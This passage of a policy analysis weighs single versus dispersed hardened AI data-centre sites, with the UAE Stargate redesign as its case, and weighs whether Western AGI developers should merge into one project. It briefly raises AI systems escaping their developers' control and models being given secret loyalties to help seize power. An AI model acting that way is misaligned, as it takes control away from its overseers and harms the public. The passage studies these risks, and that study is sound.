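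## Protecting one large site or spreading over several

An owner that wants to harden its AI compute also has to decide how many sites to have, and no layout is best for secrecy, surviving an attack and inspection all at once. The model weights are easier to keep secret if there are few copies in few places. To keep computing after an attack, the owner needs several sites, preferably so far apart that one enemy can't reach them all. Inspectors checking an agreement would prefer a few large sites that are easy to see.

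The choice between one large site and several concerns only the number of sites, not the number of firms that own or use them. One company can own a hundred campuses, and one developer can use them all.

### The redesign in the United Arab Emirates

The UAE faces this choice with one of the largest AI projects outside the United States, a 5-gigawatt campus planned for 26 square kilometres (10 square miles) of Abu Dhabi. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the project. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt site that will cost about $30 billion.

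The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters article from 11 September 2026, reports that the campus will probably become a network of sites across the country. All the details of the redesign come from unnamed people:

| Claim | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|
| The UAE is revising its plans | Six |
| The project will probably become a network of sites, some possibly underground | Four |
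| The new design includes drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment | Three |
| The first phase stays in place, with some protection from air attack | Two |
| Sites with the most sensitive data may go inside mountains | Two |
| Builders will probably use blast-resistant concrete and add backup power and cooling | One |

The six included a US official, a Western diplomat and industry executives, so the report doesn't depend on one organisation. But Reuters couldn't establish how close the UAE was to a final plan, or how much the changes would cost. G42 neither confirmed nor denied the redesign, replying that work was progressing as planned and that the project's details were "subject to continuous review".

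Later news doesn't settle the matter. In late October, EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) said that the new plan was not final and that G42 had announced plans to harden its infrastructure without giving specifics. G42's data-centre division expected to deliver the first 200 megawatts in the last quarter of the year. On 17 November, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026) still said they were due before the end of 2026.

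If the reports are right, the redesign won't reduce the risk for some time. Until the UAE builds other sites, all of the project's compute will be at Stargate UAE. Once all 5 gigawatts are running, the project would lose a fifth of its capacity if it lost Stargate UAE. Iran's armed forces have published a map that they say shows the site's location, and two people confirmed to Reuters that it is near an air base that hosts US troops.

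### Three layouts compared

Suppose an owner wants 1 gigawatt of capacity and can build one site, four sites of 250 megawatts linked by fibre, or a hundred sites of 10 megawatts.

| | One large site | Four linked sites | A hundred small sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Lowest risk | Higher risk | Highest risk |
| Destruction of most capacity | Highest risk | Lower risk if the sites are far apart | Lowest risk |
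| Inspection | Easiest | Manageable | Very difficult |
| Cost | Lowest | Somewhat higher | Highest |
| Training speed | Fastest, with any method | Almost as fast, with enough fibre | Slow for most methods |

**Theft.** If each site has an independent 1 per cent chance a year of having the weights stolen, the yearly chance of at least one theft is 1 per cent with one site, 3.9 per cent with four and 63 per cent with a hundred. This assumes that every site holds a full copy and is equally well guarded, which a hundred small sites probably wouldn't be. The figures cover only thefts that begin at a site. A break-in through the developer's office network could succeed with any of the three layouts.

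**Destruction.** An attacker who can destroy three sites would remove all the capacity in the first layout, three-quarters in the second and 3 per cent in the third. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of small sites, since a 1-gigawatt campus would take more drones to destroy than a single hall, unless the drones hit a shared substation. Spreading capacity over four sites helps much less if one enemy can reach them all.

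**Inspection.** If an agreement required ten resident inspectors per site, the layouts with 1, 4 and 100 sites would need 10, 40 and 1,000 inspectors. Small sites are also harder to find, so spreading compute over many of them to protect it from missiles makes inspection harder. Outsiders would find it harder to judge the size of underground sites from satellite images, although these sites would still need power lines and a way to get rid of heat.

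Spreading over several sites costs more because it requires more gates, guards, grid connections and fencing. A single square plot of 26 square kilometres needs about 20 kilometres of fence. The same area needs about 41 kilometres if it is split into four separate squares, and about 204 kilometres if it is split into a hundred.

Four sites linked by dedicated fibre could probably train a model almost as fast as one site. Epoch AI modelled a training run across 23 sites and estimated that splitting it up would slow each step by less than 5 per cent under favourable assumptions. An owner with a hundred sites would have to either buy fast links to all of them or merge updates less often, which can harm the model. Small sites are better suited to generating text for reinforcement learning.

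Four linked sites always rank between the best and worst choices in the table, so they are a reasonable compromise for an owner worried about both theft and war, but only if it can afford to protect all four properly.

### What physical protection costs

Larry Hall, whose company sells bunkers, estimates that an underground data centre in the United States would cost more than $2,000 per square foot, about twice as much as building above ground (Jones 2026, *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*). He estimates that construction would take more than three years, compared with one and a half to three for an ordinary data centre. Hall knows the business but has a financial interest in it.

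Several companies in Israel build data centers underground to protect them from missiles, which allows a rough check on costs. Calcalist's *Techtonic to invest over $140 million* and Data Center Dynamics' *MedOne to build two underground data centers in Israel* give figures for the underground projects. Globes' *AI data center planned for Beit Shemesh as Modi’in center opens* gives costs for two other projects, which it doesn't describe as underground.

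| Project | Underground | Planned cost (shekels) | Area (square metres) | Cost per square metre (shekels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Techtonic, Beit Shemesh | Yes | Over 500 million | 15,000 | 33,000 |
| MedOne, Kfar Yona | Yes | Over 1 billion | 30,000 | 33,000 |
| Modi'in expansion | Apparently not | 150 million | 7,000 | 21,000 |
| Yoav Park | Apparently not | 350 million | 20,000 | 17,500 |

The underground projects cost 1.6 to 1.9 times as much per square metre, which is close to Hall's ratio, but their absolute cost of less than $900 per square foot is much lower than his. These are planned figures, and they may not cover the same equipment. The Techtonic figure is Calcalist's estimate; the company promised only "hundreds of millions" of shekels, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Techtonic planning 16MW underground data center in Bet Shemesh, Israel*.

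Cost per square foot can mislead for AI sites because they pack so much expensive equipment into a small area. Globes also describes a large AI data centre in Beit Shemesh that could reach 220 megawatts on 54,000 square metres and cost more than $2 billion. That is about $9 million per megawatt, close to the figure for Techtonic's underground site.

The Beit Shemesh plan allows about 2,600 square feet per megawatt. If building underground adds $1,000 per square foot, as Hall's figures suggest, a 1-gigawatt site with the same density would cost an extra $2.6 billion. If it instead doubles the cost of the buildings, about $9 billion per gigawatt by Epoch AI's estimates, the extra cost would be $9 billion. The chips and buildings for such a site cost about $24 billion together, so going underground would add 11 to 38 per cent to that cost.

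On replacement cost alone, the extra spending pays for itself only if it lowers the chance of losing the site over its life by 11 to 38 percentage points. A reduction that large may be plausible for a site within range of Iranian missiles but is hard to believe for one in Wisconsin. The calculation leaves out deaths and lost work, which could justify spending more. Owners can't count on insurance to cover the loss, because almost all data-centre policies exclude damage from war, according to an insurance broker quoted in Forbes' *AI Data Centers Are Now A Big Geopolitical Risk*.

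Most underground data centres use an existing cave, mine or bunker (Miller, 2026, *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers*), which avoids some of the digging. But few such spaces are large enough for leading AI. The cheapest project that Hall's company has priced is an existing bunker of 54,000 square feet for $45 million. At the density planned in Beit Shemesh, it would hold about 20 megawatts, so a gigawatt would take about 50 such bunkers.

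Cheaper measures include nets that catch drones and equipment that jams their signals. Forbes cites estimates of $5 million to $20 million for fences, gatehouses and vehicle barriers, and a couple of hundred thousand dollars to the "low millions" for a counter-drone system. A security consultant put the total for advanced security at up to 5 per cent of construction costs, which is up to about $450 million for a gigawatt of capacity on Epoch AI's figures. These numbers come mostly from companies that sell the equipment or advice. US law lets only certain government agencies jam or shoot down drones, so American operators can't use every measure.

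Building a data center underground protects its chips better than its ability to keep running. Oracle claimed that its bunker in Jerusalem could keep running after a direct missile hit, according to The Algemeiner's *Oracle Opens First of Two Cloud Data Centers in Israel* (2021). But a missile that destroyed the substation or the cooling equipment above ground could still stop an underground site, even if every chip survived. The owner would lose weeks or months of computing, but it wouldn't have to wait for new chips.

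### Which costs repeat at every site

Some costs barely depend on a site's size. Each new site needs its own gatehouse, grid connection, control room and spare parts. Staffing one guard post around the clock takes at least five people (168 hours a week at 40 hours each is 4.2 full-time jobs, before holidays). An owner that divides a gigawatt among a hundred sites pays for all of these a hundred times. At the lowest estimate in Forbes, $5 million per site, fences and barriers alone would cost $500 million.

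Other costs depend on the total amount of compute. Shielding for 2,800 racks costs about the same in one building as in four, and so does blast-resistant concrete if the total floor area stays the same.

The owner can also pay for some things once and use them at every site, such as a vetting programme, a team to test and sign software, and a set of security features in the chips. It can reuse the design of a hardened building too, although different ground or a different enemy may require changes. A flaw in any of these shared parts could affect every site.

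Air defences are harder to classify. An interceptor battery covers a limited area, so four distant sites may need four batteries. But a site near a refinery or desalination plant might fall within an area that the government already defends. Jones quotes the analyst Jesse Marks, who argues that Gulf states should include data centres in these existing defences. The cost of dispersal therefore depends partly on where the sites are. A site near an existing target may be better defended but also face more attacks.

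### Serving users multiplies the copies

A developer can train a model on one guarded campus and still have copies of its weights all over the world, because every machine that serves users needs them. A trillion-parameter model fills the memory of about 25 H100s, so 100,000 H100s could hold up to 4,000 copies. Thousands of copies in one building, behind the same guards and network, are less of a security problem than one copy in each of ten countries, because each country adds staff, contractors and a government that might gain access.

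Stargate UAE could become another place where OpenAI's weights are stored. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said the finished site could give all of the country's government bodies and businesses access to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times. If the site runs those models, it will hold their weights, even if OpenAI trains them elsewhere. In that case, dividing the later phases among several sites would protect the service from missiles but give thieves more places to try to steal the weights.

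Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) explains that running models near users improves performance and lowers bandwidth costs. But the time saved is usually small compared with the seconds many models take to start answering, so a developer could serve many distant users from a few guarded sites. Data laws and the risk that someone cuts an undersea cable are better reasons to put copies of a model abroad.

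A developer can protect model weights from destruction without running many sites. The computer scientist Murat Kantarcioglu told Jones that the cheapest way to protect data is to store copies in different regions. The developer could keep one encrypted backup offline, far from the training site, and store the keys elsewhere. This protects against permanently losing the model and adds only one target for thieves. A backup doesn't replace lost computing capacity, which is the expensive part.

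### Separate rules for training and inference sites

One possible answer is to regulate training and inference sites differently. Training needs a large amount of compute in one place but doesn't have to be near users, so governments could require a few large training sites to accept inspectors and strict protection. Inference sites could be smaller, more numerous and subject to lighter rules.

This works fairly well for inspection and sabotage. Inspectors who want to limit new models could focus on the sites where developers train them. An inference service can survive the loss of one site if other sites hold the same model and have spare capacity, so each site needs less protection from missiles.

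Basing a site's protection on whether it trains or runs models works badly against theft. An inference site holds the finished weights that the training site produced, so a thief would choose whichever site had weaker guards. Protection against theft therefore has to depend on which models a site holds.

The line between training and inference is also unclear. Reinforcement learning uses inference to generate training data, and Brookings counts inference for research as part of developing leading models. A developer could do much of that work at a lightly regulated site. This loophole could be large if inference comes to make up most AI computing. Brookings cites a McKinsey projection that inference will use more energy than training from 2027, although a 2025 study by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute found the trend unclear.

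### Keeping the strongest models in hardened sites

Another answer is to restrict developers' most capable models to hardened sites and let older or weaker models run anywhere. This addresses theft directly by limiting the number of places that hold the most valuable weights. It also removes the need to decide whether a particular job is training or inference.

The main drawback of hardening only one site is lost capacity. If a developer hardens one of five equal sites, its best model can use at most a fifth of the developer's compute. A site that follows the draft SL5 standard would have no internet connection, so the public couldn't use the model. Customers might then move to a competitor that accepted more risk. A lower level of protection, such as SL3 or SL4, could allow a public service but would leave the model more exposed to attacks that states treat as a top priority.

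A time limit would make this restriction less burdensome. The developer could first use a new model internally at a hardened site, then release it more widely once it was no longer far ahead of others. If the compute needed for a given performance falls threefold a year, a rival could train an equivalent model after one year with a third of the compute, so stealing the original would save it less. But age doesn't make a model safe if it could help someone make a biological weapon, so the restriction on such models would have to depend on what they can do.

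Putting all the strongest models at one hardened site would also make that site an obvious target for sabotage. A developer could instead use two hardened sites in different regions. The second would give thieves another place to try, but it could take over some of the work if an attack destroyed the first.

Restricting the strongest models is the better protection against theft, though it is expensive. Governments could still use separate rules for training sites to decide where to send inspectors. Neither measure helps much if one army can reach all the hardened sites.

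### Where to put the sites

Four sites in one country may share an enemy, a government and a power grid. A Brookings paper considers what changes when American companies build leading AI sites abroad. It finds that foreign sites may be acceptable, and that the risks depend on the host country, the operator and the work done there. The paper sets out questions for a longer project and doesn't rank countries. The project is supported by Google.org, the philanthropic arm of Google, which builds data centres itself.

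Building a site abroad gives the host government some power over it. The host may have legal authority to make a company disclose data or change its operations. It may also gain leverage in a diplomatic dispute, because the owner can't easily move billions of dollars of equipment. An American operator brings the site under American authority as well as the host's. Richardson, Yi and colleagues, in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute*, studied 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and put US companies' share at 48 per cent. At Stargate UAE, which G42 is building and OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate, both governments would have some legal reach.

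Brookings points out that no agreement with a host state can guarantee a site's physical safety, and that even expensive defences may not stop sustained swarms of cheap drones or attacks on the power supply. Iran would have to hit more targets to disable the proposed UAE network, but all of them would still be close to Iran. Officials are considering putting the most sensitive sites in mountains in parts of the north and north-east, which are nearer to Iran than Abu Dhabi is. The rock would protect the servers, but defenders would have less time to intercept a missile.

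Spare power is one reason companies consider sites abroad despite these risks. Brookings lists slow grid connections, local opposition and shortages of skilled labour as obstacles in the United States, but says the country gets power to new sites faster than most. Gulf states offer cheap energy, permissive rules on where to build, and investment. In July 2026 the US government made the UAE more attractive by letting G42 and American companies there obtain advanced chips without export licences, according to EnterpriseAM.

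Electricity is limited even in the UAE. The full 5-gigawatt project could use the equivalent of a quarter of the country's current electricity demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). Splitting the project among several sites would put less strain on any one grid connection but wouldn't lower total demand, and the sites might still share power plants or transmission lines.

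An owner that wants real independence between sites may therefore have to use more than one country. A site in Abu Dhabi and another in Texas would be much harder for Iran to destroy together than two sites in the Emirates. But if both held the weights, two governments would each have authority over a site with a copy, and the owner would have to keep spies out of both sites.

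## One joint project or several competing firms

Governments could also change the number of organisations that train the leading models, for example by merging the developers into one project. Such a merger would leave fewer organisations using the chips, but every chip could stay in the same building and under the same owner.

At the end of 2025, the five largest US developers together used 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone. Pooling all their compute would immediately give the leading project about eleven months of growth at OpenAI's 2025 rate. The project could use all the pooled compute for research only if it stopped serving the public.

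### What the main proposals would do with the chips

The best-known plan for a US national project comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In November 2024, its top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to the news site MeriTalk. The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. The US military controlled the original Manhattan Project, but this version would probably leave the chips with companies. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* reports that leading AI companies would receive long-term contracts and funding. If five companies won contracts, there could still be five sets of model weights to protect.

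A stricter version would use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president control the distribution of materials, services and facilities that national defence requires. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a government project that claims so much compute that nobody else can train a leading model. The companies would stay private and formally own their chips, but the government would decide how the chips were used. A literal reading of the law seems to allow this, but experts disagree about whether it would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

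Supporters of an international project often model it on CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries fund together. Such a laboratory would start with no AI chips, so its members would have to buy new ones, rent them or take them from companies. At the 2025 rate of sales, matching the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would take about seven weeks of the world's supply of AI chips.

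*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, from the research organisation Forethought, proposes a different precedent: Intelsat, which governments founded to build and own a global system of communications satellites. Satellites had large commercial uses, as AGI would, whereas the atomic bomb was military and CERN is scientific. William MacAskill develops the idea in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which he describes as work in progress. A small group of democratic countries would own the project, with votes weighted by their shares, and it would have a temporary monopoly on developing AGI. The monopoly is meant to prevent any one country from controlling the result and to leave time to slow down. Enforcing it would require much of the verification that a treaty needs, because chips outside the project could be used to train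 a competing model.

Under the remaining option, separate firms keep their own chips and weights but follow common security rules. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. The cartel would enforce shared standards, such as distinct hardware for military AI, and firms that refused to comply could lose access to valuable markets. These standards are meant to make military systems distinguishable from civilian ones, so they would need additions to protect model weights.

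Nationalising AI companies is a separate question from merging them, since a government could own part of five companies and still have five networks to defend. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders were both open to public stakes in AI companies in June 2026. Ackerman (2026) goes further in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, arguing that oligarchs shouldn't control a technology he compares to a weapon of mass destruction. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats such demands as a familiar reaction to every major technological revolution.

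The United States already has a national programme, the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which uses AI for scientific research without merging its partners. Those partners have committed more than $800 million in computing, models, services and funding, according to Banyan Hill's *Who’s Going to Pay for the AI Boom?*, an investment newsletter. That is about a thirtieth of the cost of a one-gigawatt site.

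### Hadshar and Davidson's analysis

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare one joint project with several competing firms in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they call a rough research note. They define centralising as merging the existing projects or shutting down all but the leader, and they treat "Western" as mostly American.

A single project would probably have fewer systems that could fail, more money for defence than any one firm, and access to the government's best protection. It might also have fewer models to protect. But larger projects have more employees and buildings, so a project much larger than the firms it replaced could have a bigger attack surface than all of them combined. A single project might also provoke heavier and earlier attacks, before its defences were ready.

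They conclude that centralising would make the weights harder to steal but would also make thieves try harder, and they can't tell which effect is larger. They think it is more likely to stop weaker thieves than China, which has an especially strong motive and the skill to overcome better defences.

A merger would end the race among Western companies, which can push them to neglect safety. Hadshar and Davidson think this benefit is smaller than it looks, because teams inside one project can still race each other and regulation could slow separate firms without a merger. Competition also has benefits, since companies examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals. Events in 2026 fit both views of competition. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on outside evaluators, but Google announced a new model within a week of OpenAI's pause.

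A joint project's effect on the race with China is harder to predict. If pooled compute gave the United States a longer lead, the country could pause at the most dangerous stage without falling behind. But China might centralise too, or try to slow the American project, for instance by blockading Taiwan and its chip factories. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could also slow the project. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China might also find it politically difficult to pause.

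Their main worry is that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no Western competitor with the knowledge and the motive to expose its wrongdoing. It would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI than under competition. It would also be closer to the government, partly because there is only one president to deal with. A small group could find it easier to give the models secret loyalties and use them to seize power.

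Hadshar and Davidson consider several safeguards for a joint project, such as letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, and barring it by law from political lobbying or investing in the media. A powerful project might later ignore or reverse these policies, whereas a company with competitors has to keep its customers to survive.

Their best guess is that centralising is probably bad overall because it concentrates power, but they stress how uncertain this is. They list several ways they could be wrong, for example that only a single project might be secure enough, or that regulation might fail to restrain competing firms. Their conclusion also depends on how likely AI is to escape human control, which they rate as less of a danger than many researchers do. They think how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects.

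#### Whether one project is inevitable

Some supporters of a single project argue that one will emerge anyway, so it is better to design it well now. Rising training costs may reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. If training costs each project $100 billion and total revenue is $250 billion, two projects that split the revenue equally would each earn $125 billion, which still covers their costs.

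Another argument is that the first developer to automate AI research will pull so far ahead that the others can't recover. Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring the leader to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more chips. If training compute grows fivefold a year and better methods triple its effect each year, as earlier estimates suggest, a tenfold gap equals about ten months of progress. The rule would limit the leader's power but put weights on more networks, where thieves could reach them.

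### Replies to the analysis

Readers disputed much of this in published comments. One reader objected to the claim that a large project could have more attack surface, arguing that the fair comparison is between one project and all the firms together, with the same total resources. On that comparison, the reader said, three firms would have to check three sets of software and a single project only one.

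The reply was an example in which three developers have 100 employees each, but government money expands the joint project to 1,000. If each employee has the same one-in-2,000 yearly chance of helping a thief as in the earlier insider example, the chance that at least one does so in a year rises from 14 per cent with 300 employees to 39 per cent with 1,000. If the joint project kept to 300 employees, the chance would stay at 14 per cent, and it could fall if fewer of them needed access. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether a merger would bring a large expansion. Past proposals suggest that it would, since the commission's plan is to race.

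Another reader doubted that a government would secure several firms as well as one. If the firms hold similar models, a thief can choose the one with the weakest defences, as in the earlier example of four holders. More projects also mean more people who might leak secrets. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why the US government couldn't protect several firms, but they say they aren't security experts.

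One commenter wanted to compare a joint project with competing firms at the same level of capability rather than on the same date, because a thief gains more from a capable model than from a weak one. A joint project that reached a dangerous level of capability eleven months sooner would lose much of the time it needed to prepare, since SL4 alone may take 18 months or more to reach.

A different objection to having several projects is that each one adds a chance of building an AI that its developers can't control. If five independent projects each have a 5 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 23 per cent (1 − 0.95⁵). A single project would be safer as long as its own risk stayed below 23 per cent. That advantage shrinks if all five use similar methods and would make the same mistakes. A single project could also be riskier than any of the five if it had no competitors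 to notice its errors.

### Power in one project and in a few firms

The objection from power predates the Forethought analysis. In *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, published in September, Cotton-Barratt (2024) compares a dominant AI project to the ring in Tolkien's novels that lets its owner rule everyone else. He argues that organisations behave well partly because others can reward and punish them. A project that no longer depended on customers or allies would escape much of that pressure, hear less criticism and attract people who want power. Even if it treated everyone kindly, the rest of the world would depend on its goodwill.

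He thinks that with three projects, competition to sell AI would strengthen the rest of the world, which could then help punish a project that behaved badly. He would still worry, because the three could collude. Cotton-Barratt calls the essay deliberately one-sided. Hadshar and Davidson commented on it before publication, so its agreement with their analysis isn't independent support.

Having several competing firms doesn't reassure everyone who fears concentrated power. Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* that the power and wealth of today's AI companies are already the greatest risk. They describe Anthropic and OpenAI as rivals that are "fundamentally on the same side politically", even though groups linked to them spent millions of dollars on opposite sides of a congressional primary in New York. If they are right, competition between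 a few firms may keep prices down but do little to limit the firms' political influence.

Their remedies are state regulation, a tax on AI computation, and AI systems under public control. The public systems would add an alternative to the companies rather than replace them all with one government project. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, similarly objects to a handful of companies deciding who can work on leading models. He accepts that the dangers of advanced AI are real, and proposes a well-funded research commons. If either the public systems or the commons trained leading models, they would also have weights to protect.

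### Whether a government can secure several firms

If a government can protect five developers about as well as one, there is little security reason to merge them. Firms can cooperate on security while they compete, as Anthropic and OpenAI staff did on the draft SL5 standard. A government could also vet employees for all the firms and pay for shared security research. Each firm would still need its own secure offices and enclaves for model weights.

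The US government hasn't yet tried to impose protection at that level. In October 2026 its new Super Intelligence Force adopted a charter and gave itself 120 days to settle how the government should handle the technology. The task force plans a system for companies to report breaches and hacks, but it discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). Two days later its chair, Jay Clayton, said the task force was considering mandatory reporting (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026).

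In November the Justice Department set up its own task force to protect US companies' AI from foreign states and criminals, as Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports. Prosecutors can deter some insiders, though probably not a foreign agency working from abroad.

A bill that Anthropic drafted for Congress would set common federal rules for separate firms. It would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to at least 50 people, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. Critics consider these criteria too narrow. A power to halt models also does little to prevent theft.

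A recent case illustrates how hard insiders are to stop. The FBI charged an OpenAI employee with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. The charge is unproven, and Clayton didn't say that a state was behind it. If true, it is evidence of a weakness at one firm, but a joint project would also have employees who could secretly record its meetings.

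The weak security measures so far may mean that the government can't secure several firms, or only that it hasn't chosen to. The best security argument for merging is that a government unwilling to impose strict security on companies might be more willing to impose it on its own project. But it would also have to secure that project well, which US intelligence agencies haven't always managed to do with their own work.

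### How rivals might respond

The leading Western AI developers have never merged, so there is no direct evidence of how China would react if they did. The political scientist Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, even when they are wrong. A leader who fears that a rival is close to a decisive advantage could launch a preventive attack. A government project with the declared aim of reaching AGI first would probably cause more of that fear than five firms competing to sell chatbots.

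Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that uncertainty is the main danger, and that a faster but more open race could be more stable. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous because it leads developers to cut corners. Their disagreement matters for a joint project, which could be slower than competing firms but also more secret. To reduce the incentive to attack, Mueller suggests better defences, threats of retaliation, or reassurance such as transparency and shared technology. A joint project could credibly offer inspections on behalf of all the developers, but inspectors from a rival state would be a security risk.

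China may not have enough compute to match an American merger. Even if it had pooled every AI chip its companies owned at the end of 2025, an estimated one million H100e, it would have had less than OpenAI alone used and about a sixth of what the five American developers used together. Smuggled and rented chips would narrow the gap. Hadshar and Davidson name China's lack of compute as one reason their pessimism about the race could be wrong.

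Being so far behind would also make theft more attractive to China, because it would have less to gain from building its own giant project and more from copying the American one. It could aim all its top-priority operations at the same weights, so a joint project's defences would have to be much better than any single firm's are now.

### Whether checks on one project would hold

Nuclear weapons are the nearest precedent for national control of a very dangerous technology, and in the United States the president alone can order their use. *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an article in War on the Rocks, reports that members of Congress have proposed limits on this power and that polls find most Americans are uncomfortable with it. The article also notes that a few chief executives now make similarly consequential decisions about releasing AI models, so keeping the firms separate doesn't guarantee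 shared control either.

A national project would depend heavily on whoever was president. Trump wrote in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and the White House accord with AI companies is voluntary. Congress can still investigate, and Engadget expects the Democratic majorities elected in November to do so. But to notice abuse in a secret project, members would have to understand it without competing developers to advise them.

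International ownership would add governments that could object. Intelsat is evidence that countries can run a valuable technology together for decades, though it faced competition from domestic satellite systems in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. It became a private company in 2001, according to Forethought. An AGI project with a monopoly might not face such competition. If the host country seized the data centres, the other members' votes could also become worthless.

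Hadshar and Davidson suggest limiting a joint project to the first stage of training and to safety tests. Several private companies would then adapt its models and sell access to them. This would keep some competition, but the project could still favour one company or cut another off. If each company received a copy of the weights, they could be stolen from nearly as many places as before the merger. If the companies instead adapted the models on the project's own machines, there would be fewer copies to protect, but the project would keep control of every model they sold.
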